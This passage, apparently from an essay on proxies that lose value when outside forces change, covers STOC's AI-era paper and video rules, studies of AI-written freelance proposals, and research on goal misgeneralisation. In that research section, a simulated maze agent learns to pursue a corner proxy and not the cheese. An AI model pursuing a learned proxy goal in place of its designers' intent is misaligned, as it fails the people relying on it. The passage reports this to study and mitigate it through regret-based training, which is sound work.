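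Academic conferences face a problem more like the one that a fall in an asset's price causes for poverty predictors. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. A paper that solved an important problem used to be good evidence that its authors understood the problem, because they could hardly have solved it otherwise. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write such papers without understanding the problem or knowing why anyone studies it.

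AI companies caused this change for their own reasons, so it is fully an outside intervention. The paper keeps part of its value, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who or what produced it, and the committee still judges mainly the paper. But the paper is now weaker evidence that its authors understand the work, which matters because people at a conference also explain their work and answer questions.

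In response, the committee limited each author to five papers for 2027, made the papers public with the authors' names, and required a video for every paper in which an author explains it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for 20 to 30 minutes with the author visible. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, but one of them has to give it. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

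Despite the limit on papers, STOC's published list has 1,665 submissions, up from an earlier level of about 800 and slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 that the committee had thought reasonable to expect. The total does not show how many authors understand their papers.

A video is a new proxy for understanding, and it may weaken too. An author could learn a script that an AI system wrote, and viewers can't interrupt a recording to ask questions. A live conversation would be harder to fake but also harder to organise. Even watching all the videos once would take the committee's 99 members six to eight hours each. The committee calls its policies experiments and won't announce its decisions on the papers until February 2027. It could test the videos by questioning a random sample of authors live and using those conversations as labels to check whether authors with good videos also give good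 answers.

### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Employers faced the same kind of change several years earlier, and there is much better data on it. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short tasks. Applicants name a price and write a short proposal. Before AI writing tools, a tailored proposal showed that the applicant had taken the time to read the advertisement, and applicants who took more time were more likely to do the job well.

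Galdin and Silbert needed a measure of tailoring that would mean the same thing before and after ChatGPT's arrival. They had a language model answer nine fixed questions about each proposal, such as whether it avoided stock phrases, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 18. They chose not to train a model on successful applications from before ChatGPT, because it would have learned what worked in the old market. On a small sample, the language model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two readers' scores were to each other.

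They compared about 960,000 applications from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with about 435,000 from after March 2024:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 2.96 | 4.63 |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point | 1.7 percentage points | none detectable |

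The last row covers only people who were hired, but it is the closest thing here to a label. The scores varied more than before, so proposals did not all become alike. An employer could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but the difference no longer helped predict who would do the job well. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took more time had lower scores.

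OpenAI released ChatGPT, and in April 2023 Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click. By adding the tool, Freelancer.com weakened a signal that its own customers relied on, much as Google did when it changed its search page while running Google Flu Trends.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined 5.8 million applications on the same website from the months around that tool's launch. The correlation between tailoring and being contacted by the employer fell by 52 percent, starting in the first month. The fall was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar jobs. Employers gave more weight to an applicant's reputation score, which reflects past work on the website and is harder to fake. This is like replacing a feature in a poverty formula, and it put newcomers with no past work at some disadvantage.

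The damage to hiring is less certain than the damage to the signal. Galdin and Silbert estimate that without informative proposals, employers would hire the most able fifth of applicants 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. These figures come from a simulation of the market before ChatGPT with the signal completely removed, so they do not describe what happened. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs, but they followed the market for only about five months after the launch, and who got hired could have changed even though the totals did not. In experiments described by Columbia Business School, the effect was smaller, and AI reduced evaluators' ability to pick out skilled candidates by 4 to 9 percent.

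Employers could adapt quickly because a short job soon shows whether the person they hired did the work well. A ministry that excludes a poor family for owning a refrigerator may never learn of the mistake.

### A mouse that learns to go to the corner

A trained AI system can also learn a proxy of its own. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward when it does what its designers want. If something else nearly always accompanies the reward in training, the system may learn to pursue that instead. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the system remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

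*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In training, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, so a mouse that has learned to find cheese and one that has learned to go to the corner behave alike in most mazes. Only a maze with the cheese elsewhere can distinguish them. A "proxy-distinguishing" shift occurs when such mazes are rare in training but common in use.

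Ordinary training is meant to maximise the average reward, but in practice it only gets close. Suppose cheese is worth 1 point and lies outside the corner in 1 percent of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. If training stops once the mouse is within 0.02 points of the best possible average, it may produce this mouse, which will fail in nearly every maze where the cheese is elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of such mazes in training is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates.

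Their remedy is to train on the mazes where the mouse has the largest regret:

regret = best reward possible in this maze − reward the mouse gets

Regret is high in mazes where the mouse could reach the cheese but ignores it, so the training process keeps presenting these mazes until the mouse learns to look for cheese. Selecting mazes by lowest reward would be a mistake, because it would favor those in which a wall blocks off the cheese and no mouse could succeed. Regret in those mazes is zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the largest regret close to zero, the mouse will do nearly as well as possible under any mix of the same mazes.

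They tested this in three simulated environments. To produce the right behaviour, ordinary training needed distinguishing mazes to make up about 10 percent of the training mazes in two environments and about 1 percent in the third. When the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded with 1 percent, and some with less.

The methods worked less well when they had to estimate the best possible reward. In the most complex environment, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. It used the highest reward reached so far in each maze as its estimate of the best possible one. High rewards were hard to reach by chance in the distinguishing mazes, so the method underestimated regret there. Given the exact best reward, the same method succeeded in all three environments whenever training included any distinguishing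 mazes.

The comparison with household assets holds in one important respect. When a poverty formula is fitted to a survey, errors about a rare group hardly affect the average, so the statistician has little reason to worry about them. Poor households with refrigerators make up 4 percent of the thousand households at the time of the survey. After the giveaway they make up 29 percent, and mistakes about them become the main source of error.

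But the mouse can see where the cheese is. The right action in each maze stays the same and only the mix of mazes changes, so this is a change in P(X). A giveaway instead changes P(Y | X). The formula counts a refrigerator the same way whether a family bought it or received it as a gift.

Training on the worst cases cannot solve that problem. A refrigerator owner's correct chance of being poor is 10 percent before the giveaway and 45 percent after it. If a statistician measured regret by squared error and minimised the larger regret of the two cases, the formula would give owners about 27 percent, which is too high before the giveaway and too low after it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recognise this limit for systems that observe only part of their situation, and their guarantee for such systems allows for the regret that no fixed policy can avoid. If the registry recorded which families had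 received a refrigerator, the formula could give those families a different estimate, and the comparison with the mouse would be much closer.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable in the unusual mazes and that designers can train on those mazes once they have found them. A programmer can easily make an unusual maze by moving the cheese, but a statistician can't create families with free refrigerators before a government hands any out. The statistician also has to pay for a long interview to learn whether each family is poor.

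An overseer can still use the idea to decide whom to interview. It could send more interviewers to the households where outside actions are most likely to have made the formula wrong, such as those with a new roof and few other goods. It would then have to correct for oversampling them when it estimates the national poverty rate. If these households make up 10 percent of the registry and half of the audit sample, each should count one-ninth as much as any other household.
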